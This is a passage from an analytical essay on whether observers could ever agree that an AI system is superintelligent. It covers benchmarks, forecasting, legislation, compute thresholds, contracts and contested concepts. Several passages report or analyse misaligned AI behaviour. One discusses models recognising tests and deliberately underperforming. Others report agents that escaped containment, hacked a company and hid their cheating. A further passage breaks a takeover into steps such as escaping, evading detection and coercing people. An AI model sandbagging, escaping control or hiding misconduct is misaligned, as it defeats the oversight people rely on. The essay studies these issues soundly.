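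The comparison needs many forecasts. Suppose that events of some kind happen 80% of the time, and that the system always says 80% while the best human says 70%. The system's score is better by only 0.01 on average, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of 0.08. Observers would need about 256 independent questions before the average lead was twice its standard error. They could collect these in a few months if the questions were about the next week, but they would have to wait until 2036 to score questions about that year, and the system might be obsolete by 2027.

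Experimental science involves similar delays. Genewein and colleagues cite AI systems that run tournaments between hypotheses to find new uses for existing drugs. A tournament can rank the candidates, but only trials in patients can show whether a drug works. Because one success could be luck, observers would also have to follow a series of proposals and compare the results with what human researchers achieved with similar resources.

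### Work that has no agreed check

In strategy, philosophy and the design of institutions, people often cannot agree on how good a piece of work was, even after they see the outcome. If a system drafted an unusual constitution and the country that adopted it prospered, political scientists could argue for decades about whether the constitution was the reason, because nobody can rerun the country's history under the old one. An argument in ethics may have no outcome to judge it by.

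Step 2 is closest to the truth, but it is still too strong. People can recognise a good deal of bad work, because they can follow an argument they could not have invented and notice when it contradicts itself. They have much more trouble telling work as good as the best expert's from work that is far better, and a verdict on superintelligence depends on telling the two apart.

METR has begun to use tasks of this kind. It asked models to design new evaluations of AI and had its own researchers score the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The staff considered none of the designs useful. But the summary also reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have reached "borderline above the bar" on such tasks, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.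 Perhaps a design can clear METR's bar without being useful, or perhaps the two statements concern different models. Judges can easily agree while the work is poor, but a label like "borderline" suggests that agreement will become harder as the work improves.

For now, AI judges would be worse than human judges in philosophy, since models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in another of METR's tasks. If models later seem to do better than people, somebody will have to confirm that, which raises the original problem again. Regnault faced a similar circularity with thermometers and resolved it by comparing instruments of different construction. Observers could likewise compare the judgments of several models from different companies. However, those models have learned from much of the same text, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between instruments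 that have little in common.

METR's verdicts are firmer when the work can be checked. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) called it "a substantial step above" an earlier model, Fable 5.1, on verifiable tasks. METR was uncertain whether Mythos 5.2 could fully automate AI research and development, but thought it unlikely.

### When a test runs out of hard questions

Even a test with clear answers cannot distinguish between the best performers if it is so easy that they get nearly everything right. This is called a ceiling effect, and human-written tests are prone to it because the author normally has to know the answers.

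METR's best-known measure is a model's time horizon, the length of task that the model completes half the time. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. METR gives a model tasks of many lengths, fits a curve to its successes and failures, and finds the length at which the curve crosses 50%. If the model succeeds at almost every task, there are too few failures to locate that length.

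By January 2026 this was a practical problem. METR acknowledged in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that its test suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not do. Cotra reported in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) that Claude Opus 4.6 had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. If a definition had required a horizon of 40 hours, roughly a working week, observers could not have told whether the model met it.

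METR then added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and its full title adds that capabilities "are getting harder to measure". Longer tasks raise the tests' ceiling, but testers more often have to guess how long people would need for them instead of measuring it, as Cotra had noted of the earlier set. The open-ended tasks leave more room for improvement but depend on human judgement. Newsroom America reports that Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

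Harder tests are also expensive. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* considers a set of 50 tasks that each take a specialist 32 hours. Having two people try each task would take 3,200 hours, which could easily cost more than $1 million. According to Newsroom America, horizons on METR's original plot doubled every four months, an eightfold rise in a year. Keeping pace for one year would require tasks of 256 hours, or more than six working weeks, and the human attempts alone would cost more than $8 million. Reviewing the tasks adds to the cost. Zhou and colleagues went through five rounds of review and over 2,000 revisions to arrive at the 60 projects in ASI-Bench.

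The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyses METR's data under different assumptions about how long people need. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but the horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction if the human times were off by as much as individual people differ. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. Observers could therefore agree quite well on how fast AI is improving and still disagree about whether a given system has passed a fixed threshold.

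The same multiple increase in time horizon also does not always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found, in data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally hard for AI. Getting from a 3-minute horizon to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than getting from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that benchmark scores in general have a similar problem. Like the Mohs scale of mineral hardness, they usually rank correctly but don't show the size of the gaps.

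Time horizons have a more basic limit when applied to superintelligence. A superintelligent system would show what it can do on tasks that no human can complete, but those tasks have no human completion time, so testers have to guess one.

### Tests without a human answer key

Unsolved problems can test a system beyond its judges' own ability, because nobody has to know the answer in advance. They work best when a solution is much easier to check than to find. About a fifth of OpenAI's results are counterexamples, single cases that show a general claim to be false, and these are often easier to check than a long proof. A high score also shows that the system did something nobody had done before, which an exam with an answer key cannot show.

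The success rate is much harder to interpret. Some problems may be impossible as stated, and others may be open only because few people have tried them. Leech and colleagues point out that the rate in the October release, 372 of about 4,000 (about 9%), was well below the 45% in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The model had presumably not become worse, so the choice of problems probably explains much of the difference. Testers also cannot reuse a problem once someone has published the solution.

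Evaluators could also extend the chess approach to other work by having judges choose the better of two essays or plans and turning their choices into ratings. These ratings have no upper limit. But unlike in chess, no rule decides the winner, so the ratings measure what the judges like, and a system can raise its rating by becoming more persuasive rather than by being right more often.

Consistency checks require even less from the judges. An observer who cannot tell whether an answer is correct may still notice that two answers cannot both be correct. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr, 2023) proposed these checks and reported several failures. A strong chess engine gave opposite evaluations to boards that were equivalent under the rules. GPT-4 predicted that sports records would get worse in some years, which a record cannot do. An AI judge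 granted a defendant bail only after the testers added a crime to the defendant's history.

Paleka and colleagues later turned this idea into a score in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024). Suppose a forecaster gives each of two candidates a 60% chance of winning the same election. A trader could sell it a bet on each candidate for 60 cents, with each bet paying $1 if that candidate wins. The trader would collect $1.20 and pay out at most $1, a guaranteed profit of at least 20 cents. A larger guaranteed profit means a less consistent forecaster. Forecasters that did well on this measure also tended to have better Brier scores once the outcomes were known, so the check gives an early hint of accuracy that would otherwise take years to measure.

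Passing consistency checks is only a hint that a system is superhuman. A chess engine that rated every position as equal would pass a test of whether it rates equivalent positions the same, yet it would be useless. An inconsistency proves that the system has made a mistake, but the chess engine tested this way was superhuman despite its mistakes, and human experts contradict themselves too. Observers can use these checks to refute a claim that a system is flawless, but to support a claim that it is superhuman, they need to know how often the best humans fail the same checks.

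All these methods assume that the system performs as well as it can. In November 2026 METR published a study of 19 tests of alignment (whether a model behaves as its developers intend) and 36 tests of capability. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, and they often detected that an environment looked fake. A system that recognises a test could deliberately do badly on it, and every observer would then record the same misleading score. This weakens the evidence from failures more than the evidence from successes, because a failed attempt at a proof may be deliberate, while a valid proof shows that the system can produce one.

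### What observers could settle now

The table shows where observers could already agree that a system beats the best human experts, assuming it does and they have decided whom to compare it with.

| Kind of work | What decides | What people still have to judge | Could observers agree today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Games with fixed rules | The result | Time limits and equipment | Yes |
| Software, including finding security flaws | Running the code | Whether others could maintain it | Yes, on whether it works |
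| Mathematical proof | A proof checker | Whether the formal statement is the right one, and whether it matters | Yes, on validity |
| Forecasting | The event | Which questions to ask | Yes, after a wait |
| Experimental science | Repeated experiments | How important the finding is | Often, after a longer wait |
| Strategy, philosophy, institutional design | Nothing agreed | Nearly everything | Only that poor work is poor |

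A system's results in the upper rows may not carry over to the last one. Developers train models by rewarding correct answers, which is easiest where a computer can check them. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that the recent speed-up in AI progress is concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that it may not extend to work that is harder to verify. AI is therefore likely to be strongest on the tasks that observers can judge best.

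The work in the last row is enough to prevent a positive verdict under most definitions. Suppose a definition requires a system to beat the experts in 95% of 20 task families, which allows one exception. If two families have no agreed check, observers can confirm at most 18, or 90%, even if the system beats the experts in all 20. They could still agree that a system is not superintelligent if it tried its best and lost in two families that they can check. To agree on a "yes", they would have to find a check for at least one of the two unchecked families, or adopt a definition that excludes such work.

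## Definitions in bills, treaties, contracts and forecasting questions

Several people have written definitions of AGI or superintelligence for use by someone who must rule on whether a system meets them, such as a judge deciding whether an engineer goes to prison or a person settling a bet. A research paper can leave hard cases open without much harm, but these rulings require an answer.

### The Sanders–Casar bill

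In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence in the United States. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary of their bill, defines the term in two ways, and a system that meets either definition would be illegal. The first covers AI that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" over "a broad range of domains or tasks", or that somebody could easily modify to do so. The second covers AI with "sufficient capabilities to plan and execute the disempowerment of humanity".

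Most authors would call the system in the first part of the definition AGI. *A Definition of AGI* also uses "match or exceed", but unlike the summary, it specifies a well-educated adult and ten domains. If Chen and colleagues are right that models had reached human level by early 2026, those models already met the bill's definition of superintelligence, and the bill would require a new federal agency to supervise their destruction.

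Sanders and Casar probably do not intend this, because their bill also temporarily pauses the most advanced AI, and that pause would be largely pointless if the permanent ban already covered those systems. They might reply that a ban has to apply early because a human-level AI could help build a superhuman one. That is a reasonable argument for banning AGI, but not for classifying it as superintelligence.

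Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) covered the announcement on 3 September, before the bill's full text was available. Sanders's office published the text on 23 September, when Sanders and Casar introduced the bill. Stan's *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (2026) describes the first limb of the published bill as covering a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks. Cappelletti's *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) and Roll Call's *AI 'superintelligence' ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) also refer to AI that "exceeds" human ability.

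A system that only equalled people would be illegal under the summary but legal under these descriptions. But journalists could easily shorten "match or exceed" to "exceed", and Sanders's own staff seem to have done so. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, a press release from his office on the day of the summary, referred to systems that "surpass human intelligence". A court would have to follow the wording of the statute, and the word "match" there could decide a case.

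Observers could also disagree about what counts as an easy modification. Adding memory aids was enough to raise GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 to nearly 100%, which one observer might call an easy modification and another might call a different system. Still, without the phrase about easy modification, a developer could avoid the ban by shipping a model with one essential part switched off.

The bill also names "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call lists the ability to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceive humans, and modify its own functions. These would be much easier to test for than superintelligence, but some current systems may already have them. Axios reports that the OpenAI agents that hacked the company Hugging Face in July tried to hide their cheating. Accounts of the bill differ on whether such a system would be illegal. Casar described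 the bill as banning systems with these characteristics, while Stan describes self-modification as a warning sign for the new department to watch for.

Violators could face up to 20 years in prison, so American courts would ask whether the definition gives fair notice of what is forbidden. In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law that covered crimes with "a serious potential risk of physical injury to another". Judges had to imagine the ordinary version of a crime and estimate how dangerous it was, and the Court had failed in four earlier cases to find a consistent method. A judge applying the second limb would have to imagine an attack on humanity and estimate whether the AI's capabilities were "sufficient", which looks at least as hard. The question may never reach a court, since Cappelletti thinks the bill is unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled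 Congress.

### Three conditions in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill

Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal had introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938) a year earlier. It defines superintelligence by three characteristics, and a system must have all of them or be easy to modify so that it does:

- it can operate autonomously and effectively for long periods, in open-ended environments and in pursuit of broad objectives;
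- it can match or exceed human cognitive performance across most domains or tasks;
- it can "potentially exhibit the capacity" to modify or enhance itself in ways that could plausibly escape human control, which poses unprecedented risks to humanity.

The second characteristic is almost the same as the first part of the Sanders–Casar summary. In S. 2938 it is not enough by itself, so a very capable system that only answers questions would not count as superintelligent. Requiring all three characteristics makes the definition much narrower but also gives observers three things to disagree about. The third is the hardest to judge because it includes the words "potentially" and "plausibly". An observer who thinks any system that writes software might someday rewrite itself could decide that today's coding agents meet it, while one who wants to see a demonstration could reject almost every system.

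Their disagreement would have little effect, however, because S. 2938 uses its definition of superintelligence only to direct research and does not ban systems that meet it. The bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, which would tell Congress how close systems were to superintelligence and propose responses, including possible nationalisation. Developers of any system trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations would have to take part or risk fines of at least $1 million a day. This threshold is less vague than the definition, and developers can calculate in advance whether a system will exceed it.

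### Why nobody can test for catastrophe by watching

The British Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill covers AI that can seriously damage national security through its "capability to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective relevant human authorities", according to Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. The bill makes no comparison with human intelligence. ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, drafted it, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it. Private members' bills of this kind rarely become law.

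A definition like this focuses on the dangers its supporters fear, so arguments about poetry or chess become irrelevant. But it can separate superintelligence from intelligence in general. A narrow program that was extraordinarily good at breaking into power grids might meet the British definition even if it were useless at everything else, while a system that surpassed every scientist might not meet it if the system had no way to act on the world.

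Observers also cannot test whether a system meets the definition by letting it try to disempower all of humanity. If it succeeded, it would cause the catastrophe that the law is meant to prevent, and nobody could enforce the law afterward.

Waiting to see whether anything happens is weak evidence too. Suppose that a system has a chance $p$ of causing a catastrophe on any given day. The chance that it gets through $n$ days without one is

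$$(1-p)^n$$

If the daily risk of catastrophe, $p$, is about 0.3%, the chance of 1,000 days without one is still 5%. That daily risk amounts to roughly a two-in-three chance of catastrophe within a year, so almost three years without a catastrophe would not rule out a risk this high at the usual 95% level. The calculation also concerns only what a system is likely to do. Both the British bill and the second limb of the Sanders–Casar definition would cover a system that could overthrow a government but never would, even though its record would be perfect.

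Testers can break a catastrophe into steps and test in a closed environment whether a system can carry out each one. For a takeover, the steps might be escaping the developer's computers, avoiding detection, acquiring money and equipment, persuading or coercing people, and surviving the government's response. Two observers could watch the same tests and still disagree about whether the whole plan would work. If one thinks the system has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of the five steps, given success at the earlier ones, the plan has a 59% chance of working. If the other puts each step at 60%, the chance is 8%. Neither bill specifies which of these figures would be "sufficient" or would count as a capability.

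In the Hugging Face attack, more than 1,000 OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, and Sanders's office adds that OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover the breach. This is good evidence that AI systems can manage the first two steps against one company's defences in 2026, but much weaker evidence about the last two. Whether a system has the capability also depends on the defenders, so an unchanged system might lose it because a government improved its security.

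### Counting operations instead

Because of these difficulties, drafters often regulate computing power instead. The longest worked-out proposal is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that thinks superintelligence built with current methods would probably kill everyone. It defines superintelligence as "AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks". Inspectors would decide whether a training run was legal by counting the arithmetic operations used to train the model, without having to apply this definition.

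| Proposal | Operations used in training | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft agreement | $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ | Authorities must approve and monitor the training |
| MIRI draft agreement | Above $10^{24}$ | Prohibited |
| Sanders–Casar bill | $10^{25}$ or more | Paused until a new department has set rules |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Above $10^{26}$ | Developer must join the testing programme |

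The count is fairly easy to make. A language model's training takes about

$$C \approx 6ND$$

operations, where $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model and $D$ is the number of word fragments it learns from. A model with 70 billion such values that learns from 15 trillion fragments needs about $6.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations. MIRI's agreement would prohibit that training, while neither American bill's threshold would affect it.

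Inspectors can also check the developer's figure from the hardware. An Nvidia H100, a common AI chip, can do about $10^{15}$ operations per second, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the same training would take about 4.4 million chip-hours, or about five weeks on 5,000 chips. If the two estimates differed by a factor of ten, somebody would have miscounted or lied. The two methods have different sources of error, as did the thermocouple and the alcohol thermometers that gave the same freezing point for mercury.

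Secret training is the main threat to this kind of agreement. Scher and colleagues would therefore require any group of more than 16 H100s, or their equivalent, to be in a monitored facility. At the same 40% utilization, 16 hidden chips would take about 18 days to reach $10^{22}$ operations, the threshold for requiring approval, but about five years to reach $10^{24}$, the threshold for prohibition.

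Observers can still disagree about the total. S. 2938 defines computing power to include the resources used to "train, validate, deploy, and run" AI. Suppose a developer uses $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations to train a new model and another $4 \times 10^{25}$ to run an older model that writes the new model's training examples. The developer must join the programme only if both count, because the total is then $1.2 \times 10^{26}$. A regulator could settle this dispute with one sentence, but not a dispute over "human cognitive performance".

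Observers can agree on how many operations a model's training took and still know little about what the model can do. Scher and colleagues estimate that training took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 and about $5 \times 10^{24}$ for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The proposal would prohibit new training on that scale, though hardly anyone thinks either model is superintelligent. The threshold is deliberately low to leave a safety margin, and inspectors who enforce it would not be ruling that a model is superintelligent.

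Scher and colleagues are open about the weaknesses. They acknowledge that nobody knows how much training would produce dangerous abilities, and they chose low thresholds because setting them too high could be disastrous. They also cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the operations needed for a given level of ability by a factor of three each year. If that continued, a fixed limit $T$ would allow, after $t$ years, the same ability as

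$$T \times 3^t$$

operations would have bought at the start. After a little over four years, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations would match one that originally needed $10^{26}$. The limit would not have changed, and inspectors would agree about compliance as well as ever, but they would be permitting models a hundred times as advanced by this measure.

Progress can also come in jumps, which give less warning. The transformer, the design behind current language models, alone cut the computing needed by a factor of about 7.2. Models can also gain ability by using more computing when they answer, which a limit on training doesn't cover, and some future method might need far less computing. For these reasons MIRI's proposal would also restrict research into better algorithms, though Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. This restriction would require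 some of the judgement that the count had avoided, because somebody must decide which research advances AI towards superintelligence.

A regulator could instead keep revising the number. S. 2938 lets the Secretary of Energy propose a new definition of an advanced system, but the definition takes effect only after Congress passes a joint resolution. This protects developers from sudden changes, but it is probably too slow if a year's delay makes the threshold three times too high. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than $10^{25}$ operations poses a systemic risk, but the developer may argue that it does not. Observers then agree on when the presumption applies, but may still disagree about whether the model poses a systemic risk.

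### System X under these rules

Applying these rules to System X, the imaginary system tested on 1,000 cognitive tasks, shows how much their results can differ for the same machine. The first part of the definition in the summary does not specify who "human" refers to, so the table gives three readings.

| Rule | What the testers' results show | Does it apply to X? |
|---|---|---|
| Sanders–Casar, first limb, median adult | X wins 98% | Yes |
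| Sanders–Casar, first limb, best individual experts | X wins 60% | Yes, if the 600 tasks come from many fields |
| Sanders–Casar, first limb, largest organisations | X wins 5% | Probably not |
| Sanders–Casar, second limb | Almost nothing | Cannot tell |
| Hawley–Blumenthal | At most one of three characteristics | Cannot tell |
| British bill | Almost nothing | Cannot tell |
| MIRI's definition | X loses to the median adult on 2% | No |
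| Any compute threshold | Nothing | Look at the training records |

A prosecutor would probably win under the first limb, because "human" ordinarily means a person, not a corporation, and X beats the typical person and, more often than not, the best one. Changing "a broad range" to "most", as in Stan's account of the introduced bill, would not help the defence, because 60% is still most. X would then be illegal as a superintelligence even though it does not meet the definitions of Good, Bostrom in 1998, or Genewein and colleagues.

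Either limb is enough, so nobody would need to settle the second. Without the first limb, the testers would have to start again. Their tasks might include hacking, persuasion and logistics, but wins against experts would not show whether X could combine those skills against people trying to stop it. The 50 tasks on which X beat the largest organisations would be worth examining first, because many people would worry if they were all attacks on well-defended networks, but few would if they were all translation.

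### An executive order that renames AI

President Trump's executive order of 29 September 2026 produces almost perfect agreement about what "Super Intelligence" is. It directs federal agencies to call AI "Super Intelligence" or "SI" in new official communications. *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026), an analysis by the American law firm Wiley, explains that the term incorporates the existing legal definition of AI, which is a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions that influence real or virtual environments, for objectives that humans set.

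A spam filter and a program that recommends films both do this. Any two lawyers would probably agree that both are Super Intelligence under the order. They would also agree that neither far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, so the definition is highly reliable but not valid as a test of superintelligence in the older sense. The order does not present it as such a test, since it changes a name and leaves existing statutes, regulations and contracts alone. Roll Call reported that Trump's stated reason for the change was that the word "artificial" makes AI "sound fake".

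The older sense of the term still matters because other people are using it in legislation. Croxton (2026), in *'Super Intelligence'*, noted that Trump was rebranding AI with an existing term of art. NIST, the federal standards agency, renamed its AI overview page *Super intelligence* (2017) the day after the order. A reader who goes from that page to a bill banning "artificial superintelligence" could easily think that Sanders wants to ban ordinary AI such as spam filters. The bill's definition would prevent a court from making that mistake, but voters rarely read the definitions in bills.

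The order also directs Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, to draft and submit a legal definition of SI. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'*, gives the deadline as 60 days, which fell on 28 November. No draft appears to have become public by early December, though Kratsios could have submitted one without publishing it. Wiley expects the proposal to build on Kratsios's speech to the UN Security Council about growth, competitiveness and model testing. If so, the new definition will probably be about as broad as the old one. Either way, only Congress could put it into statute.

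### Appointing a judge

Parties that cannot agree on a definition can still agree on who will decide what meets it. The US government did this for "frontier" models, meaning the most capable ones. In June 2026, the White House order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government early access to these models. The Congressional Research Service notes that the scheme's benchmarking process is classified. According to heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, the National Security Agency (NSA) will use a secret benchmark to decide which models qualify, and developers may ask in advance how the NSA is likely to rule.

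Secrecy prevents developers from training a model on the test questions, but outsiders cannot repeat the test or find errors in the answer key. The scheme produces one official verdict per model, and nobody outside the government can tell whether a second team using the same benchmark would have reached the same verdict.

Microsoft and OpenAI tried several judges in turn to decide whether AGI had arrived. Under their original partnership, OpenAI's board would decide, and Microsoft's licence covered only technology from before AGI. The audit by Aguilera Briones finds that OpenAI's Charter doesn't say who makes this decision. The partnership did, but it chose an interested party, since the board could have ended some of Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI.

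In December 2024 the technology news site The Information reported that the companies had also agreed on a financial test. OpenAI would have achieved AGI when it had systems capable of generating about $100 billion in profit, the most that its earliest investors were entitled to receive. Past profits are easier to agree on than intelligence. But Alphabet, Google's parent company, earned about $100 billion in 2024, mostly from advertising, without being credited with building AGI. A company that built AGI and gave it away would fail the test. The parties could also disagree about whether a system was "capable" of generating the required profit, because they would have to estimate profits that OpenAI had not yet earned.

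On 28 October 2025 the companies announced a different arrangement, in which an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and some of Microsoft's research rights would last until then or until 2030, whichever came first. The announcement did not give the panel a definition of AGI or explain how the companies would choose its members. It also mentioned a compute threshold for models that Microsoft might build with OpenAI's technology before any declaration, so the contract used both expert judgment and a measurable proxy.

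A panel removes the conflict of interest and guarantees an answer, but it does not make the answer reliable. Suppose that 60% of qualified experts would call a system AGI and 40% would not. A panel of five, picked at random and deciding by majority, would say "yes" 68% of the time. Two such panels would reach opposite verdicts 43% of the time. The companies would get a binding decision either way, but with only one panel they would not learn how much it depended on who was chosen.

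OpenAI and Microsoft no longer need a definition of AGI. In April 2026 they revised their agreement again, so that OpenAI's payments continue through 2030 regardless of its technological progress, up to a total cap, and Microsoft keeps its licence through 2032. When OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that AGI had arrived, the payments did not depend on whether he was right. The companies may have had many commercial reasons for the change, but they had billions of dollars at stake and a strong incentive to draft a workable definition, and they ended up using dates instead.

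### Questions that forecasters must resolve

Forecasters cannot replace the event with a date, because the date is what they are trying to predict. Metaculus, a website that collects forecasts, has a well-known question about when somebody will announce the first general AI system. One unified system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test (a conversation in which judges try to tell the machine from a person) that can include images and audio;
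- assemble a detailed model car from its instructions, using suitable robotic equipment;
- score at least 75% in every subject of a large multiple-choice exam called MMLU, and 90% on average;
- solve 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems on the first attempt.

MMLU, like Humanity's Last Exam, contains errors, so even the last two conditions, which look like the easiest, can be hard to judge. *Are We Done with MMLU?* (Gema and colleagues, 2024) found errors in 57% of the virology questions it sampled, so even a flawless system could score below the required 75% in that subject. Whoever resolves the question must decide whether to follow the written rule or correct the exam, and forecasters who expected the other choice would feel cheated.

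The model car task tests physical skills, which neither Morris and colleagues nor Chen and colleagues require. Someone who agrees with them could believe that AGI arrived in 2026 and still forecast a much later date on Metaculus, because robot hands have improved more slowly than language models. The word "unified" also means that a developer cannot pass by combining an unrelated chatbot, robot controller and coding program.

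Metaculus also asks about a "weakly general" system, which must, among other things, pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver Loebner Prize. The Loebner contest last took place in 2019 and never awarded that prize, so forecasters have no past winner to compare with. In 2025 Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* that people who chatted for five minutes with both GPT-4.5 and a human picked the model as the human 73% of the time. Forecasters could accept that result and still disagree about whether five minutes with ordinary participants is the right kind of test.

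Money makes such disputes worse. In 2025, the betting site Polymarket ran a question on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, would wear a suit before July. He went to a NATO summit in a black jacket and matching trousers, which several news organisations called a suit. After more than $200 million in trading, holders of a digital token who vote on disputed questions ruled that it was not. Everyone had seen the same photographs, but they disagreed about what counts as a suit. Bettors are unlikely to agree on how to settle a question about "superintelligence" that gives no further criteria.

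A forecasting question can avoid judging the system by asking what a company will announce. Observers then need only read the announcement, but even that can be ambiguous. Brockman's "welcome to the AGI era" could be read as OpenAI announcing AGI or only as its president expressing enthusiasm on social media. A company can also make an announcement whenever it likes, so the forecast would be partly about its marketing.

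Some private bets specify the procedure more fully. In 2002 the inventor Ray Kurzweil bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by 2029. Three judges will each interview the computer and three people for two hours apiece. To pass, the computer must convince at least two judges that it is human, and the judges' overall ranking must place it as at least as human as two of the three people. The bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, on whether AI can do at least eight of their ten listed tasks by the end of 2027, relies more on trust because the two men will judge the result themselves.

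In a question on superintelligence, Metaculus asked how many months will pass between weakly general AI and a system that can do any task humans could do in 2021 at least as well as the best humans in each field. Like the definition by Genewein and colleagues, the question fixes a year for the human standard, but it requires no margin, so matching the best human is enough. However, "any task" allows no exceptions and is not limited to cognitive work. System X would not qualify because of the 400 tasks at which some expert beats it, and a system that surpassed every scientist could still fail because it was worse than the best midwife or ballet dancer.

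## Whether the word can have one agreed meaning

Bills, contracts and forecasting questions each define superintelligence, but no definition has become standard. A sceptic could argue that none ever will, for four reasons. The word is vague, and if that were the only problem, people could vote on a cut-off. But people may also be bound to disagree about what the word means, in which case the losers would reject the vote. If intelligence were a quantity, better measurement might eventually settle the dispute, but it may not be one. And the people best placed to choose a definition often gain from a particular verdict on whether a system qualifies, so others have little reason to trust them. These reasons are stronger together because each blocks a way around another.

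### Words that people fight over

The philosopher W. B. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that the proper use of some words, including "art", "democracy" and "social justice", "inevitably involves endless disputes", and that people can still conduct these disputes with good arguments. For example, two people who disagree about whether a painting is in oils or tempera agree on what those words mean, but if they disagree about whether it is a work of art, they may not agree on what "work of art" means.

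Gallie illustrated this with an imaginary championship in a game a bit like skittles. It has no points or judges, and the title belongs to whichever team plays best. One team bowls for speed, another for direction, and others use swerve or spin. Each has supporters who call it the true champion. All the teams developed their styles by imitating the same admired model, but no rule can determine whether speed or direction is the better way to continue it.

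Gallie set seven conditions for such a concept, and "superintelligence" meets only some of them.

| Condition | Does "superintelligence" meet it? |
|---|---|
| The word credits someone with a valued achievement | Partly. Meta promises superintelligence, but Sanders and Casar want to ban it |
| The achievement has several parts | Yes |
| People can reasonably rank the parts differently | Yes. Two sets of weights gave opposite verdicts on systems Y and Z |
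| What counts can change with circumstances, unpredictably | Yes. Fast calculation counted as a sign of intelligence until machines could do it |
| Each side knows that others use the word differently, and has some grasp of their reasons | Sometimes |
| All sides trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept | No |
| Competition between the uses plausibly helps to carry on the exemplar's achievement | Hard to say without an exemplar |

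Aguilera Briones finds that "intelligence" has several of these properties but does not decide whether its users share an exemplar. Evnine (2014), in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism*, calls a shared exemplar the key to Gallie's theory, although other interpreters play it down. Gallie needed the last two conditions to distinguish a contested concept from a confused one, in which people unknowingly use one word for two or more separate ideas. Gallie's bowling teams are rivals only because they are all trying to play the same game well.

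Nobody has built a system that everyone accepts as superintelligent, so the rival definitions have no shared example to interpret. The tradition of writing from Good to Bostrom does not supply one, because Good and Bostrom only described something that might one day exist, and their descriptions differ. Gallie did let a tradition as loose as that of the French Revolution serve as the example for democracy, but the revolutionaries had done something that later democrats could imitate.

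By Gallie's test, "superintelligence" looks more like a confused word than a contested one. That makes agreement easier, because people can clear up a confusion by giving each idea its own name. *From Mimicry to True Intelligence (TI)* (2025) similarly suggests that competing definitions of intelligence may be "answers to different questions posed in the same word". Two such questions are whether system X beats the best individual experts at most tasks and whether it beats the largest organisations at most tasks. The answer to the first is yes and the answer to the second is no, and these do not conflict.

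The diagnosis may stop applying if someone builds a machine that nearly everybody calls superintelligent. Later users would then have an exemplar and could genuinely dispute which of its features mattered.

Even then, some agreement would be possible. In Gallie's example, supporters can all acknowledge which team is currently the "effective" champion, meaning the one with the most support, while insisting that their own team deserves the title. Observers could likewise agree that a system meets the definition in a statute while still arguing that Congress chose the wrong one.

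### A thousand small steps

Bowker (2026) distinguishes contested concepts from vague ones in *When I say … essentially contested concept*. Vagueness would be a problem even if everyone agreed on which parts of superintelligence matter.

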